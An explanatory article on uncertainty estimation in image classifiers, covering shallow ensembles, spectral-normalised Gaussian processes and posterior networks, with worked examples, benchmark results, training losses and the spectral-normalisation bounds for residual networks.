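# Shallow ensembles, spectral-normalised Gaussian processes and posterior networks as uncertainty methods for image classifiers

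## Uncertainty in image classifiers and the families of methods

Shallow ensembles, spectral-normalised Gaussian processes (SNGP) and posterior networks (PostNet) are methods for estimating how uncertain an image classifier is about a given image. An ordinary classifier outputs one probability per class, and it often puts a high probability on some class even when the image looks nothing like its training data. The three methods instead output a distribution over possible class probabilities, and they take about as much computation to run as a single network.

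Most uses of such a distribution require a single number per image. For example, a hospital that passes doubtful scans to a radiologist needs a score it can compare with a threshold. Researchers have proposed more than a dozen rules for computing that score, and new methods often come with a recommended rule. When a method beats an ordinary classifier, the improvement may therefore come from the distribution it produces or from the rule applied afterwards.

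### How a classifier arrives at a probability

An image classifier is a neural network in two parts. The backbone, a deep stack of layers, turns the pixels into a list of numbers called features. The head, usually one linear layer, turns the features into one score for each class. These scores are the logits, and they can take any value. The softmax function converts the logits f₁, f₂, … into probabilities:

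πₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and researchers call that probability its confidence.

Training adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, which for one image is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. In theory, this is a sound way to get accurate probabilities. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, point out that cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, whose expected value is lowest exactly when the output matches the true class frequencies.

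This does not hold in practice because a large network can fit its training set almost perfectly. Once the network classifies nearly every training image correctly, the optimiser can still lower the loss by raising the confidence. Multiplying the three logits above by five keeps the predicted class the same but raises its probability from 0.67 to 0.993. If that class is correct, the loss falls from 0.41 to 0.007. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, saw the effect in a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the predicted probabilities got worse, as measured by cross-entropy on test images, while the test error fell from 29% to 27%.

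It is less clear how far this holds for later networks. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) re-examined the question with newer model families. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, report that the uncorrected probabilities from modern networks are often better calibrated than those from the older models that prompted the early warnings.

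All of that concerns images like the training images. On images far from them, softmax confidence can fail for a different reason. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) sketches a two-class problem in which the fitted function keeps climbing outside the range of the data. The model therefore extrapolates, giving class 1 a probability of 1 at a point far from every training example, although no data supports that value.

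*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and set negative ones to zero, can become arbitrarily confident far from the training data. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. If an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, αx eventually stays inside one region, where each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. Unless two classes have identical weights in that region, the gap between the top logit and the rest grows without limit for almost every x, so the confidence tends to 1. Dividing all the logits by a fixed constant does not prevent this, because the gap still grows without limit.

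The theorem assumes an unbounded input space, but pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so it does not apply directly to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. It explains a tendency but does not predict whether a particular photograph of an unknown object will get a confident label. They also analysed a contrasting design, the radial basis function (RBF) network, whose logits are sums of terms that shrink with distance from each training point. Far from the data, all its logits approach zero and the classes become equally probable. Researchers use the term distance awareness for uncertainty that grows as an input moves away from the training data. SNGP is an attempt to build this property into a deep network.

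### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data and would remain even with unlimited training data. If a photograph is so blurred that the animal in it could be a cat or a small dog, training on more photographs of cats and dogs would not settle which it is. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge, and more data could reduce it. For example, a network trained only on images of animals and vehicles has no basis for classifying even a sharp photograph of a house number until it is also trained on house numbers.

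Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, mapped both kinds of uncertainty in street scenes, using a network that labels every pixel. Aleatoric uncertainty was higher at object edges and for objects far from the camera. Epistemic uncertainty was higher on visually difficult pixels, including those of a footpath that the network failed to recognise. They concluded that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify inputs unlike the training data.

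*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) traces much of the confusion about the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to each covering several quantities at once. Many of these quantities are entropies, which measure how evenly a distribution spreads its probability over the classes. "Aleatoric" may refer to the entropy that a model's predictions would keep after infinite data, to the entropy of the process that produced the labels, or to the average entropy of the individual predictions a model makes with the data it has. These three entropies can differ widely. Experimenters can't read either kind of uncertainty directly from an image, so they measure stand-ins.

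### A distribution over probabilities

An ordinary classifier outputs one vector of class probabilities, π, for an image x. A distributional method produces a second-order distribution, q(π|x), which describes how plausible each possible vector π is. Some methods give this distribution as a formula, and others only draw samples from it.

A classifier for cats, dogs and foxes is given two images, A and B. For image A, the second-order distribution puts all its weight on probability vectors very close to (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). For image B, it puts a third of its weight on each of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.01, 0.98). The mean prediction is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) in both cases. For image A, all the plausible predictions give the three classes nearly equal probability, which suggests that the image is ambiguous and the uncertainty is aleatoric. For image B, each plausible prediction gives a different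 class a probability of 0.98, which suggests epistemic uncertainty.

An ordinary network that output (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) would not show the difference, and neither would any score computed from the mean prediction alone. A second-order distribution adds spread, but a user can measure it only with an estimator (a rule that turns model output into an uncertainty number) that takes the spread into account. A distributional method can also help when its spread is ignored, because averaging several predictions changes the mean itself. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues note that ensembles had a long record of improving predictions before anyone examined their uncertainty.

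The cross-entropy baseline is the natural point of comparison. It is a single network trained with cross-entropy, and its softmax output supplies the score. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reimplemented nineteen uncertainty methods and observed that this baseline is the simplest possible distributional method, since it puts all its probability on one set of network weights and hence on one vector π.

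### Where the distribution comes from

Gillis and Trappenberg sort methods by how they generate predictions (trained members, random sampling or a closed formula) and by how much of the network is involved. Both affect how much computation a prediction takes. The table groups the methods slightly more finely, by the source of the second-order distribution.

| Source of the distribution | Methods | Work for one prediction |
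|---|---|---|
| Separately trained members | Deep ensemble | One full pass per member |
| Several heads on one backbone | Shallow ensemble | One pass |
| Approximate posterior over weights | Monte Carlo dropout, SWAG | Many full passes |
| Approximate posterior over last-layer weights | Last-layer Laplace | One backbone pass, many sampled heads |
| Gaussian noise on logits or features | HET, HET-XL | One pass, then cheap samples |
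| Gaussian process output layer | SNGP, GP | One pass, then cheap samples |
| Dirichlet distribution from the network's output | Evidential deep learning, PostNet | One pass |

A deep ensemble is the most direct construction. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained copies of one network from different random starting weights, shuffled the training images separately for each, and averaged the members' probabilities. They recommend five members. Giving each member its own random resample of the data, as is standard for ensembles of decision trees, made their results worse. Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard because independently trained networks reach different solutions. They add that the advantage narrows once the individual members are properly calibrated. A shallow ensemble attaches several heads to a single backbone, each with its own output vector.

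Bayesian methods treat the weights as unknown and estimate their posterior, the distribution over weights that remain plausible after training. The posterior cannot be computed exactly for a deep network, so the methods differ in how they approximate it.

Monte Carlo dropout uses dropout, a training technique that switches off a random subset of units at every step. It keeps dropout on at test time, passes the image through the network many times and averages the softmax outputs. Gal and Ghahramani showed that this approximates Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, a layered statistical model of unknown functions.

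SWAG (stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian) continues training a network that has nearly converged and saves its weights at regular intervals. It fits a Gaussian to the saved weights and samples new weights from it to make predictions. Mucsányi and colleagues draw 30 samples and recompute the network's normalisation statistics for each.

The Laplace approximation takes a trained network and centres a Gaussian on its weights. The curvature of the loss sets the Gaussian's width, so weights that the data barely constrain vary the most. Mucsányi and colleagues apply it only to the last layer, which does not require retraining the backbone.

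Heteroscedastic classifiers (HET) add noise nearer the output rather than to the weights. HET predicts a Gaussian over the logits, with a variance that depends on the image. HET-XL instead places the Gaussian over the features just before the head. It builds the covariance from a low-rank part and a diagonal part, samples features, passes them through the head and averages the resulting probabilities. The benchmark also includes Kendall and Gal's classifier under the name HetClassNN, which predicts logit noise for aleatoric uncertainty and uses Monte Carlo dropout for epistemic uncertainty.

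SNGP replaces the head with an approximate Gaussian process, whose variance rises away from the training points. It also constrains the backbone so that distances between features reflect distances between images. Mucsányi and colleagues test the same head without the constraint and call that version GP.

The remaining distributional methods output a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over probability vectors with one positive parameter per class. The proportions between the parameters determine the mean, and a larger total makes the distribution narrower. Evidential deep learning (EDL) turns each logit into a positive pseudo-count, which is treated as a number of observed examples of that class, and adds one to get the Dirichlet parameter. Its loss penalises the mean's distance from the correct label, the variance, and the pseudo-counts of wrong classes. PostNet instead computes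 each class's pseudo-count from the density of that class's training images around the new image in feature space.

The claim that the three main methods need about as much compute as one network is fairly well supported. Mucsányi and colleagues timed forward passes on ImageNet batches at 0.061 seconds for the cross-entropy baseline, 0.065 for the shallow ensemble, 0.085 for PostNet, 0.092 for SNGP and 2.1 for Monte Carlo dropout. The state of the computing cluster affects the smaller differences, but it doesn't explain why dropout took about 35 times as long as the baseline.

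### Methods without a second-order distribution

Deterministic methods output an uncertainty score directly. They are serious rivals, since most of them are cheap and some target one task specifically.

Temperature scaling adds one parameter to the baseline, the temperature, and fits it on held-out images after training. It divides every logit by the temperature, which keeps the logits in the same order, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change. For example, a temperature of five turns logits of 10, 5 and 0 into 2, 1 and 0.

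The Mahalanobis method records, in several layers of a trained network, the mean feature vector of each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes. It changes the pixels of a new image slightly to sharpen the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar images, then scores the image by its distance to the nearest class mean, measured in units of that covariance. A small classifier trained on held-out images of both kinds learns how to weight the layers. No other method in the benchmark uses unfamiliar images in this way, so any comparison of how well the methods detect them has to account for this advantage.

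Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) constrains the backbone in the same way as SNGP and fits one Gaussian per class, each with its own covariance, to the features just before the head. It uses low density under these Gaussians as a sign of epistemic uncertainty and softmax entropy as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty.

Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) drops the softmax. It learns a centre for each class and computes a similarity that decays with distance from that centre. The uncertainty is one minus the largest similarity. A penalty during training keeps the output sensitive to changes in the input. Mucsányi and colleagues had memory and stability problems with DUQ on ImageNet, and report its results only on the smaller CIFAR-10.

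Two other methods add an extra output to the network. Loss prediction trains this output to match the cross-entropy loss on each image, and correctness prediction trains it to estimate the probability that the predicted class is right.

### Tasks and metrics

Whether an uncertainty score is good depends on what somebody wants to do with it. Five tasks recur in the literature.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means distinguishing inputs that are unlike the training data from inputs that resemble it, and is the usual proxy for epistemic uncertainty. Mucsányi and colleagues mix equal numbers of both and compute the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that a random OOD image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random in-distribution one. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

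Correctness prediction also uses the AUROC, which here is the chance that a wrongly classified image gets a higher score than a correctly classified one. In both tasks, the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score doesn't change it.

In the refusal task, also called abstained or selective prediction, the classifier declines to answer on the most uncertain images. The accuracy–coverage area is the average accuracy on the remaining images as the share of refusals rises from none to nearly all. Suppose a classifier gets eight of ten images right. If the two errors have the highest uncertainty, accuracy rises from 0.8 to 0.89 after one refusal and to 1 after two, and the average over all ten steps is 0.97. An uninformative uncertainty score would average 0.8. A classifier with nine of ten right would average 0.9 even with an uninformative score. The area depends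 on accuracy as well as the quality of the uncertainty scores, so a method can do well on correctness prediction but badly on this measure because it classifies fewer images correctly.

Calibration asks whether confidence matches the frequency of being right. Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. The expected calibration error sorts n predictions into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence with the accuracy in each bin:

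ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m. If all 100 predictions fall in one bin and only 70 are correct, the error is 0.10. The best possible error is 0. Unlike the AUROC, this metric depends on the actual values of the scores, so they must lie between 0 and 1. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the result also depends on the choice of bins.

The last task is a proxy for aleatoric uncertainty. Several people label each image, and the entropy of their labels measures how ambiguous the image is. Experimenters compute the Spearman rank correlation between this entropy and the uncertainty score, which measures how similarly the two rank the images. Annotators agree completely on many images, which produces ties, so even an ideal score would fall short of a correlation of 1, and Mucsányi and colleagues do not know the highest correlation it could reach.

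### Datasets

CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes of animals and vehicles. Experiments on it need little compute, and most uncertainty methods were first tested on it. ImageNet, in the version usually used, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Each has a companion set with labels from several annotators, CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-ReaL respectively, and the aleatoric task uses the disagreement among those annotators. The labels in the two companion sets were collected in slightly different ways, so correlations on one are not strictly comparable with correlations on the other.

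Experimenters get OOD images either by corrupting ordinary test images or by using a dataset with new classes. CIFAR-10C and ImageNet-C add corruptions such as noise, blur or fog at five levels of severity. In tests by Mucsányi and colleagues, ImageNet accuracy drops by 27% at level two and is below 25% at level five. For new classes, according to Gillis and Trappenberg, CIFAR-10 classifiers are commonly tested on CIFAR-100 or the house numbers in SVHN, and ImageNet classifiers on the plants and animals in iNaturalist or the scenes in Places.

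A corrupted image of a cat still has a correct label, which the classifier may well predict, whereas a house number has no correct label for a classifier of animals and vehicles. Heavy blur can also make an image ambiguous to people, which is why Mucsányi and colleagues trust the human labels only up to severity two. A score that detects corrupted images may therefore reflect some aleatoric uncertainty as well as epistemic uncertainty, and it may still fail to detect images from new classes.

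## How a shallow ensemble works

In a shallow ensemble, each of M heads applies its own weights W and offsets b to the features h(x) that the shared backbone computes from an image x:

π⁽ᵐ⁾ = softmax(Wₘ h(x) + bₘ), for m = 1, …, M

One forward pass therefore produces M probability vectors, and the second-order distribution puts a weight of 1/M on each.

The extra heads add little computation because they are small next to the backbone. On ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues use a ResNet-50 backbone, which outputs 2,048 features, so a head for 1,000 classes needs about 2 million multiplications, while the backbone needs about 4 billion. Ten extra heads would add about half a percent to the total computation.

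### Where the network branches

The design goes back to *Why M Heads are Better than One* (Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2015), which proposed a family of tree-shaped networks called TreeNets. The first layers form a shared trunk, which splits at a chosen point into branches, each with its own remaining layers and output. During training, the trunk adds up the gradients from all the branches. At test time, each path from the trunk to an output is a complete network, but the trunk has to run only once.

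If the branches share no layers, they form a deep ensemble, and if they share all of them, they form a single network. Lee and colleagues expected the best design to lie in between, because early layers learn simple, generic features that vary little between networks, so storing M copies of those layers is wasteful. They tried different branching points in two ImageNet networks and concluded that sharing only the first one or two layers worked best.

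Current benchmarks split the network much later. The members of the shallow ensemble that Mucsányi and colleagues test share the whole backbone and have separate output heads. Gillis and Trappenberg call this a last-layer ensemble and describe it as the extreme case of a TreeNet. The latest split that Lee and colleagues reported, in an AlexNet-style network, came after the fifth convolutional layer and left three layers in each branch. Branches of that depth can compute their own features, which a linear head cannot do because it only reweights the shared ones.

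### Two training losses

There are two natural ways to train the heads with cross-entropy. Let pₘ be the probability that head m assigns to the correct class of a training image. The first option is to give each head its own loss and average the losses:

L(separate) = −(1/M) Σₘ log pₘ

The second is to average the probabilities first and compute one loss for the mean prediction:

L(mean) = −log[(1/M) Σₘ pₘ]

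Suppose two heads assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the correct class. Their losses are 0.105 and 1.204, which average 0.655. The mean prediction assigns the correct class a probability of 0.6, for a loss of 0.511. The loss of the mean prediction never exceeds the average of the heads' losses, because the negative logarithm is convex.

The choice also affects how strongly each head learns from the image. In both cases, the gradient for a head's logits is the gradient of its own cross-entropy times a factor. With separate losses, the factor is 1/M for every head. With the loss of the mean, Lee and colleagues derive a factor of pₘ / Σⱼ pⱼ, the head's share of the total probability on the correct class. Here the shares are 0.9/1.2 = 0.75 and 0.3/1.2 = 0.25. The table shows the upward push on the correct class's logit, which is the factor times (1 − pₘ).

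| Head | Probability of the correct class | Push with separate losses | Push with the loss of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175 |

Head B still gets the larger push, but only half of what it would get from separate losses. The reduction is much greater when one head is badly wrong. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the push on the weaker head falls from 0.495 to 0.0099. As long as one head is right, the loss of the mean does little to correct the others. The same factors scale the gradients from the heads into the backbone, so the shared features also depend more on the heads that are already right.

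A variant of the second loss averages the logits instead of the probabilities. Lee and colleagues argued that either kind of averaging sends identical gradients to every member and so removes diversity. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is true only for averaged logits, since averaging probabilities gives each member a different gradient. When the members are linear heads on one backbone, averaging their logits is equivalent to using a single linear head, so the network makes the same predictions as an ordinary classifier.

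Mucsányi and colleagues train their shallow ensemble on the loss of the mean prediction.

### Why separately trained heads converge

Heads that share a backbone but have separate losses tend towards the same weights. This is easiest to see when the features are frozen, so that training changes only the heads. Each head is then a linear softmax classifier on fixed features, and its cross-entropy is convex in its weights, so there are no separate minima for different heads to converge to.

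A convex loss can have many minima or none. Adding the same vector to every class's weights leaves the probabilities unchanged, so many sets of weights can fit equally well. If the features separate the classes perfectly, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow and has no finite minimum. Weight decay solves both problems by adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖W‖² to the loss, where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights (here including the offsets). The penalised loss is strictly convex and has exactly one minimum. All M heads have the same features, labels and penalty, so they have the same minimum.

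This also matters when the backbone is trained. The features then change at every step, but all the heads share them. If training reaches a point where every gradient is zero, each head must be at the minimum of its own convex problem for the final features, so the heads must be identical. Members of a deep ensemble can differ because each learns its own features, and that problem is not convex. Lee and colleagues say that random initialisation does not produce enough diversity in convex models.

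Any disagreement that remains between the heads comes from their random starting weights, and its size depends on when training stops. This disagreement shrinks quickly in directions of feature space where the training features vary a lot. In directions that the training images hardly use, the difference between two heads shrinks almost entirely through weight decay, which multiplies it by (1 − ηλ) at each step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, about 37% of the original difference remains after 100,000 steps.

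Leftover disagreement between the heads may be useful, because an unfamiliar image may have features in those neglected directions, and the heads would then disagree on it more than on training images. But the amount of disagreement would depend on the scale of the starting weights, the weight decay and the number of steps, none of which measures how much the network has learned about images like it.

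### Learner collusion

The convexity argument does not cover the loss of the mean prediction, which depends on all the heads jointly. Two heads that each give the correct class a probability of 0.6 have the same loss as two heads that give it 0.9 and 0.3, so heads can disagree without increasing this loss. But if all the heads are identical, every head's factor is 1/M, the gradients match those of separate losses, and nothing pushes the heads apart.

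Jeffares and colleagues investigated why training on the loss of the mean prediction works badly for ensembles of whole networks, even though people use the mean prediction at test time. They define diversity as the average of the members' losses minus the loss of their mean prediction, which is 0.655 − 0.511 = 0.144 in the example above. The loss of the mean therefore equals the average loss minus diversity, so an optimiser can lower it by making the members either more accurate or more diverse.

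Ensemble members can appear diverse without improving the ensemble's prediction. Suppose two models both correctly predict 10 in a regression problem. If one prediction shifts to 15 and the other to 5, their mean is still 10, but the models now appear highly diverse. Jeffares and colleagues call this learner collusion, where members bias their outputs in opposite directions and the biases cancel in the average.

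They tested for it on four regression datasets, using a training loss that they could shift gradually from separate to fully joint training. Diversity stayed low over most of the range and rose sharply near the joint end, often to well above the ensemble's squared error. They then removed each model's constant offset relative to the ensemble's average output. This eliminated about half of the diversity of the jointly trained ensembles without changing their mean prediction. Dropping a few models at random seriously harmed jointly trained ensembles but had little effect on the others, as one would expect if each model depended on the rest to cancel its errors.

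Joint training also did worse at classification. On ImageNet, five separately trained ResNet-18 networks reached an accuracy of 68.1%, against 62.7% for five trained jointly, and separate training was also more accurate for the other seven architectures tested. Because collusion usually appeared only when training was fully or almost fully joint, the researchers suggest that partly joint training may be workable.

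These experiments used separate networks, so they give only indirect evidence about heads on a shared backbone. Classification also limits collusion in a way that regression does not, because probabilities cannot exceed 1. If five heads give the correct class an average probability of 0.999, none of them can be below 0.995. The heads therefore have to agree on images that the network fits almost perfectly. This may partly explain why Mucsányi and colleagues measured almost no disagreement between heads on CIFAR-10, where networks usually fit the training set very closely. ImageNet is harder to fit, so the heads can differ more, whether or not their differences are meaningful.

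### Ways to keep the heads different

Separately trained heads converge because they minimise the same loss, so one remedy is to give each head a different loss. Gillis and Trappenberg list a design that does this, called multi-head multi-loss. For example, one head's loss might count mistakes on cats double, while another's counts mistakes on dogs double. Each loss still has one minimum, but the minima differ, so the heads remain different however long training lasts. They should disagree most on images where the weighting matters, such as an image of an animal that could be either a cat or a dog, which makes their disagreement closer to aleatoric than to epistemic uncertainty.

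Training each head on a different random sample of the images has a similar effect. When whole networks are trained this way, each one misses many of the images. Lee and colleagues calculate that a sample drawn with replacement, and as large as the original dataset, leaves out about 37% of them. The loss should matter less for a shallow ensemble, because the backbone still learns from every image that reaches at least one head.

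Repulsive last-layer ensembles train every head on the same data but add a loss term that penalises similar outputs, so identical heads are no longer the best solution. The designer chooses the weight of this penalty, and a heavier weight produces more spread on the same images and labels, so the size of the spread means little until someone checks it against actual errors.

Multiple choice learning, which Lee and colleagues adapted to deep networks, uses each training image to update only the member with the lowest loss on it. With four separate networks on CIFAR-10, the members divided the classes among themselves almost completely. At least one network was right on 93% of test images, but each network alone was right on only 19% to 27%, and averaging their probabilities gave 28% accuracy. The method can also separate members that start out identical. With five copies of one ImageNet network,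 the share of images that at least one copy classified correctly rose from 57% to 73% within 3,000 steps. The members disagree mostly because they have specialised in different classes, so their disagreement is weak evidence of whether an image is unfamiliar.

Other designs add a new source of variation. An epinet is a small auxiliary network, attached to the main one, that models epistemic uncertainty. One can also combine several heads with Monte Carlo dropout, so that predictions vary both between heads and between random passes. Gillis and Trappenberg consider it an open question how much diversity is achievable on a shared representation. They also cite a recent finding that the members of BatchEnsemble, a related method in which each member rescales a common set of weights, were nearly identical in function.

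### The limits of a fixed backbone

All of these remedies change the heads or the loss, and they may not be enough if the backbone discards the information that the heads need. The most direct evidence comes from regression. Schäfer, Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble*, studied models that predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces on them. Each head outputs a number, and the variance between heads, σ², serves as the uncertainty. For a prediction with error Δy, the training loss is

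½ [Δy²/σ² + ln(2πσ²)]

For a given error, this loss is lowest when σ² equals Δy², so training directly rewards heads whose predictions spread out where their mean is wrong. Neither classification loss has a term that ties the spread to the error in this way.

Schäfer and colleagues started from networks trained with the usual squared-error loss and used a last-layer Laplace approximation to draw a set of heads for each. They then continued training with the loss above, adjusting either the heads alone or the whole network. The table gives their scores for energy uncertainty. A score of 100 means the predicted uncertainty matches the actual error on every structure, 0 means it is no more informative than a single constant for all structures, and a negative score means it is worse than that constant.

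| Material | Laplace, before further training | Heads alone | Whole network | Shallow ensemble trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small peptide | −1.5 | −1.0 | 1.1 | 4.7 |
| Water | 22.5 | 28.6 | 34.9 | 49.8 |
| Barium titanate | 41.5 | 14.8 | 5.4 | 73.8 |
| Ionic liquid (BMIM) | −77.5 | −137.6 | 65.6 | 64.8 |
| Carbon | −16.4 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 31.7 |

The ionic liquid is the clearest case. Some of its structures had an unusually low density, and the model made large errors on them even though its predicted uncertainty was low. Schäfer and colleagues conclude that the backbone had mapped these structures to almost the same features as ordinary ones, so no linear head could separate them. Adjusting only the heads made the score worse, but adjusting the backbone as well moved the unusual structures to a different region of feature space and raised the score to that of an ensemble trained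 from scratch.

This does not hold for every material. Training the whole network helped only modestly for three of the others. For barium titanate, both kinds of further training lowered the score, and training the whole network lowered it more.

In a second experiment, which added force uncertainty to the loss, Schäfer and colleagues compared four ways of making the initial heads differ. Two of these, adding random noise to a trained head and training on overlapping subsets of the data, gave poor uncertainty estimates, and adjusting the heads alone barely changed them. When they trained the whole network, all four starting points beat a constant uncertainty in nearly every case, so the choice of starting point mattered less than whether the backbone could adapt.

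Image classifiers use a different loss and different data, so the numbers do not apply to them, but the problem with the features does. Each head gives the same output for two images with identical features. If a backbone trained on animals and vehicles maps a house number to the features of a cat, all M heads will treat it as a cat, however much they disagree on other inputs. To prevent this, the backbone must keep the features of unlike images apart, which is the purpose of the constraint in SNGP.

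## How a spectral-normalised Gaussian process works

SNGP gives an ordinary classifier a constrained backbone and a Gaussian process head. Both changes follow from an argument about distance awareness. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method, and *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) revised it.

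### The argument for distance awareness

A classifier can learn how labels depend on images only in the region its training data come from, which Liu and colleagues call the domain. Outside the domain, the labels could follow any pattern. Liu and colleagues therefore look for the prediction with the smallest loss under the worst possible labels outside the domain. They treat this minimax problem as a game against nature, in which the classifier chooses its probabilities first and nature then chooses those labels.

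Suppose a three-class classifier predicts (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) for an image from outside the domain. If the true class is the second or third, the cross-entropy loss is −log 0.05, or about 3.0. With the uniform prediction (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the loss is about 1.1 whichever class is true. Any other prediction gives some class a probability below ⅓, so its worst-case loss is higher. Liu and colleagues prove the same result for a broad family of strictly proper scoring rules. The proof does not apply to expected calibration error, because a classifier can reach a calibration error of zero by ignoring the image and always predicting the overall class frequencies.

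For K classes, they write the full solution as

p(y|x) = p(y|x, inside) · P(inside) + (1/K) · P(outside)

The classifier should use its learned prediction for images inside the domain and a uniform prediction for images outside it. The proof treats these two cases separately, so it does not show that blending the two predictions is best when an image's membership is uncertain. Suppose an image has a 40% chance of lying inside the domain, where the learned prediction is (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). Weighting the two predictions by their probabilities gives (0.56, 0.22, 0.22), with a worst-case expected loss of 1.18, but a prediction of (0.36, 0.32, 0.32) lowers that loss to 1.10. The best prediction still depends on how likely the image is to lie inside the domain, which is the conclusion the case for the method needs.

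The more important assumption is that labels outside the domain are adversarial. Liu and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that the uniform prediction is conservative, and optimal only if this assumption holds and the classes are all distinct in meaning. They give the counterexample of a CIFAR-100 pickup truck shown to a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which has a truck class. It is sensible for the classifier to favour "truck" here, just as it is sensible to favour a known class when shown a corrupted image of it.

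An informal argument links domain membership to distance. To judge whether an image belongs with the training data, a model needs some notion of how far away the image is. The 2022 definition calls a classifier distance-aware if some summary of its output, such as its entropy or variance, is a monotonic function of the image's average distance from the training data. Because it uses the average, this definition can require equal uncertainty at a training point and in an empty gap. If the training points lie at −3 and 3 on a line, for example, the points 0 and 3 both have an average distance of 3. A Gaussian process, which the inventors present as the classic distance-aware model, is far more uncertain at 0 because its uncertainty depends on whether there are training points nearby, which is closer to what a user wants.

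An ordinary linear head has neither property, because its confidence grows with the features' distance from the boundary between classes, even beyond the training data.

### Feature collapse

No output layer can distinguish images with identical features, so replacing the head is not enough. Suppose each image consists of two numbers, and the first alone separates the training classes. A backbone could output the first number and discard the second. It would then give the feature 1 to both a typical training image, (1, 0), and an image unlike any in the training set, (1, 50), a problem called feature collapse.

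According to Liu and colleagues, driving the cross-entropy loss towards zero pushes the training features away from the decision boundary. The backbone does this by stretching the feature space along the few directions that separate the classes, which leaves it insensitive to changes in other directions. This need not reduce accuracy on familiar images.

Liu and colleagues show the effect on two crescent-shaped classes of points in a plane. When they gave a 12-layer network a Gaussian process head but left the earlier layers unconstrained, its uncertainty still depended strongly on distance from the decision boundary. Once they constrained those layers, the uncertainty resembled that of a Gaussian process fitted directly to the coordinates.

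To rule out collapse, the backbone h must satisfy a two-sided condition for every pair of images x and x′:

L₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x, x′)

Here d is the distance between the images, and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The lower bound keeps different images from having the same features. The upper bound keeps a small change in the image, such as faint noise, from changing the features greatly.

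### Spectral normalisation

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can scale the distance between two inputs. For multiplication by a matrix W, this factor is the largest singular value of W, also called its spectral norm. A matrix that multiplies one coordinate by 3 and the other by 0.5 has a spectral norm of 3.

After each training step, SNGP estimates the spectral norm λ of every weight matrix in the backbone. If λ exceeds a chosen limit c, SNGP multiplies the whole matrix by c/λ. With c = 0.9, the matrix in the example would then multiply its two coordinates by 0.9 and 0.15. SNGP estimates λ by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector points in the direction that the matrix stretches most. SNGP's inventors found one iteration per training step sufficient.

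A limit on stretching gives only the upper bound directly. The lower bound comes from the structure of residual networks, in which each block adds a correction g(x) to its input:

h(x) = x + g(x)

Suppose g has a Lipschitz constant of at most α, with α below 1. The distance between two outputs is then at most the distance between the inputs plus the distance between the corrections:

‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖ + ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α) ‖x − x′‖

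For the lower bound, the difference between the inputs equals the difference between the outputs minus the difference between the corrections. The triangle inequality gives

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ + α ‖x − x′‖

and moving the last term to the left gives

(1 − α) ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

When α < 1, the correction can cancel only part of the difference between two inputs. At α = 1 it can cancel all of it. For example, if g(x) = −x, the block maps every image to zero.

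For a stack of n blocks, the bounds multiply to (1 − α)ⁿ and (1 + α)ⁿ. The Wide ResNet-28-10 in the original CIFAR experiments has 12 residual blocks. If the result applied to all 12, the bounds would be as follows.

| Lipschitz limit α per block | Smallest possible distance factor | Largest possible distance factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.0002 | 130 |
| 0.9 | 0.000000000001 | 2,200 |

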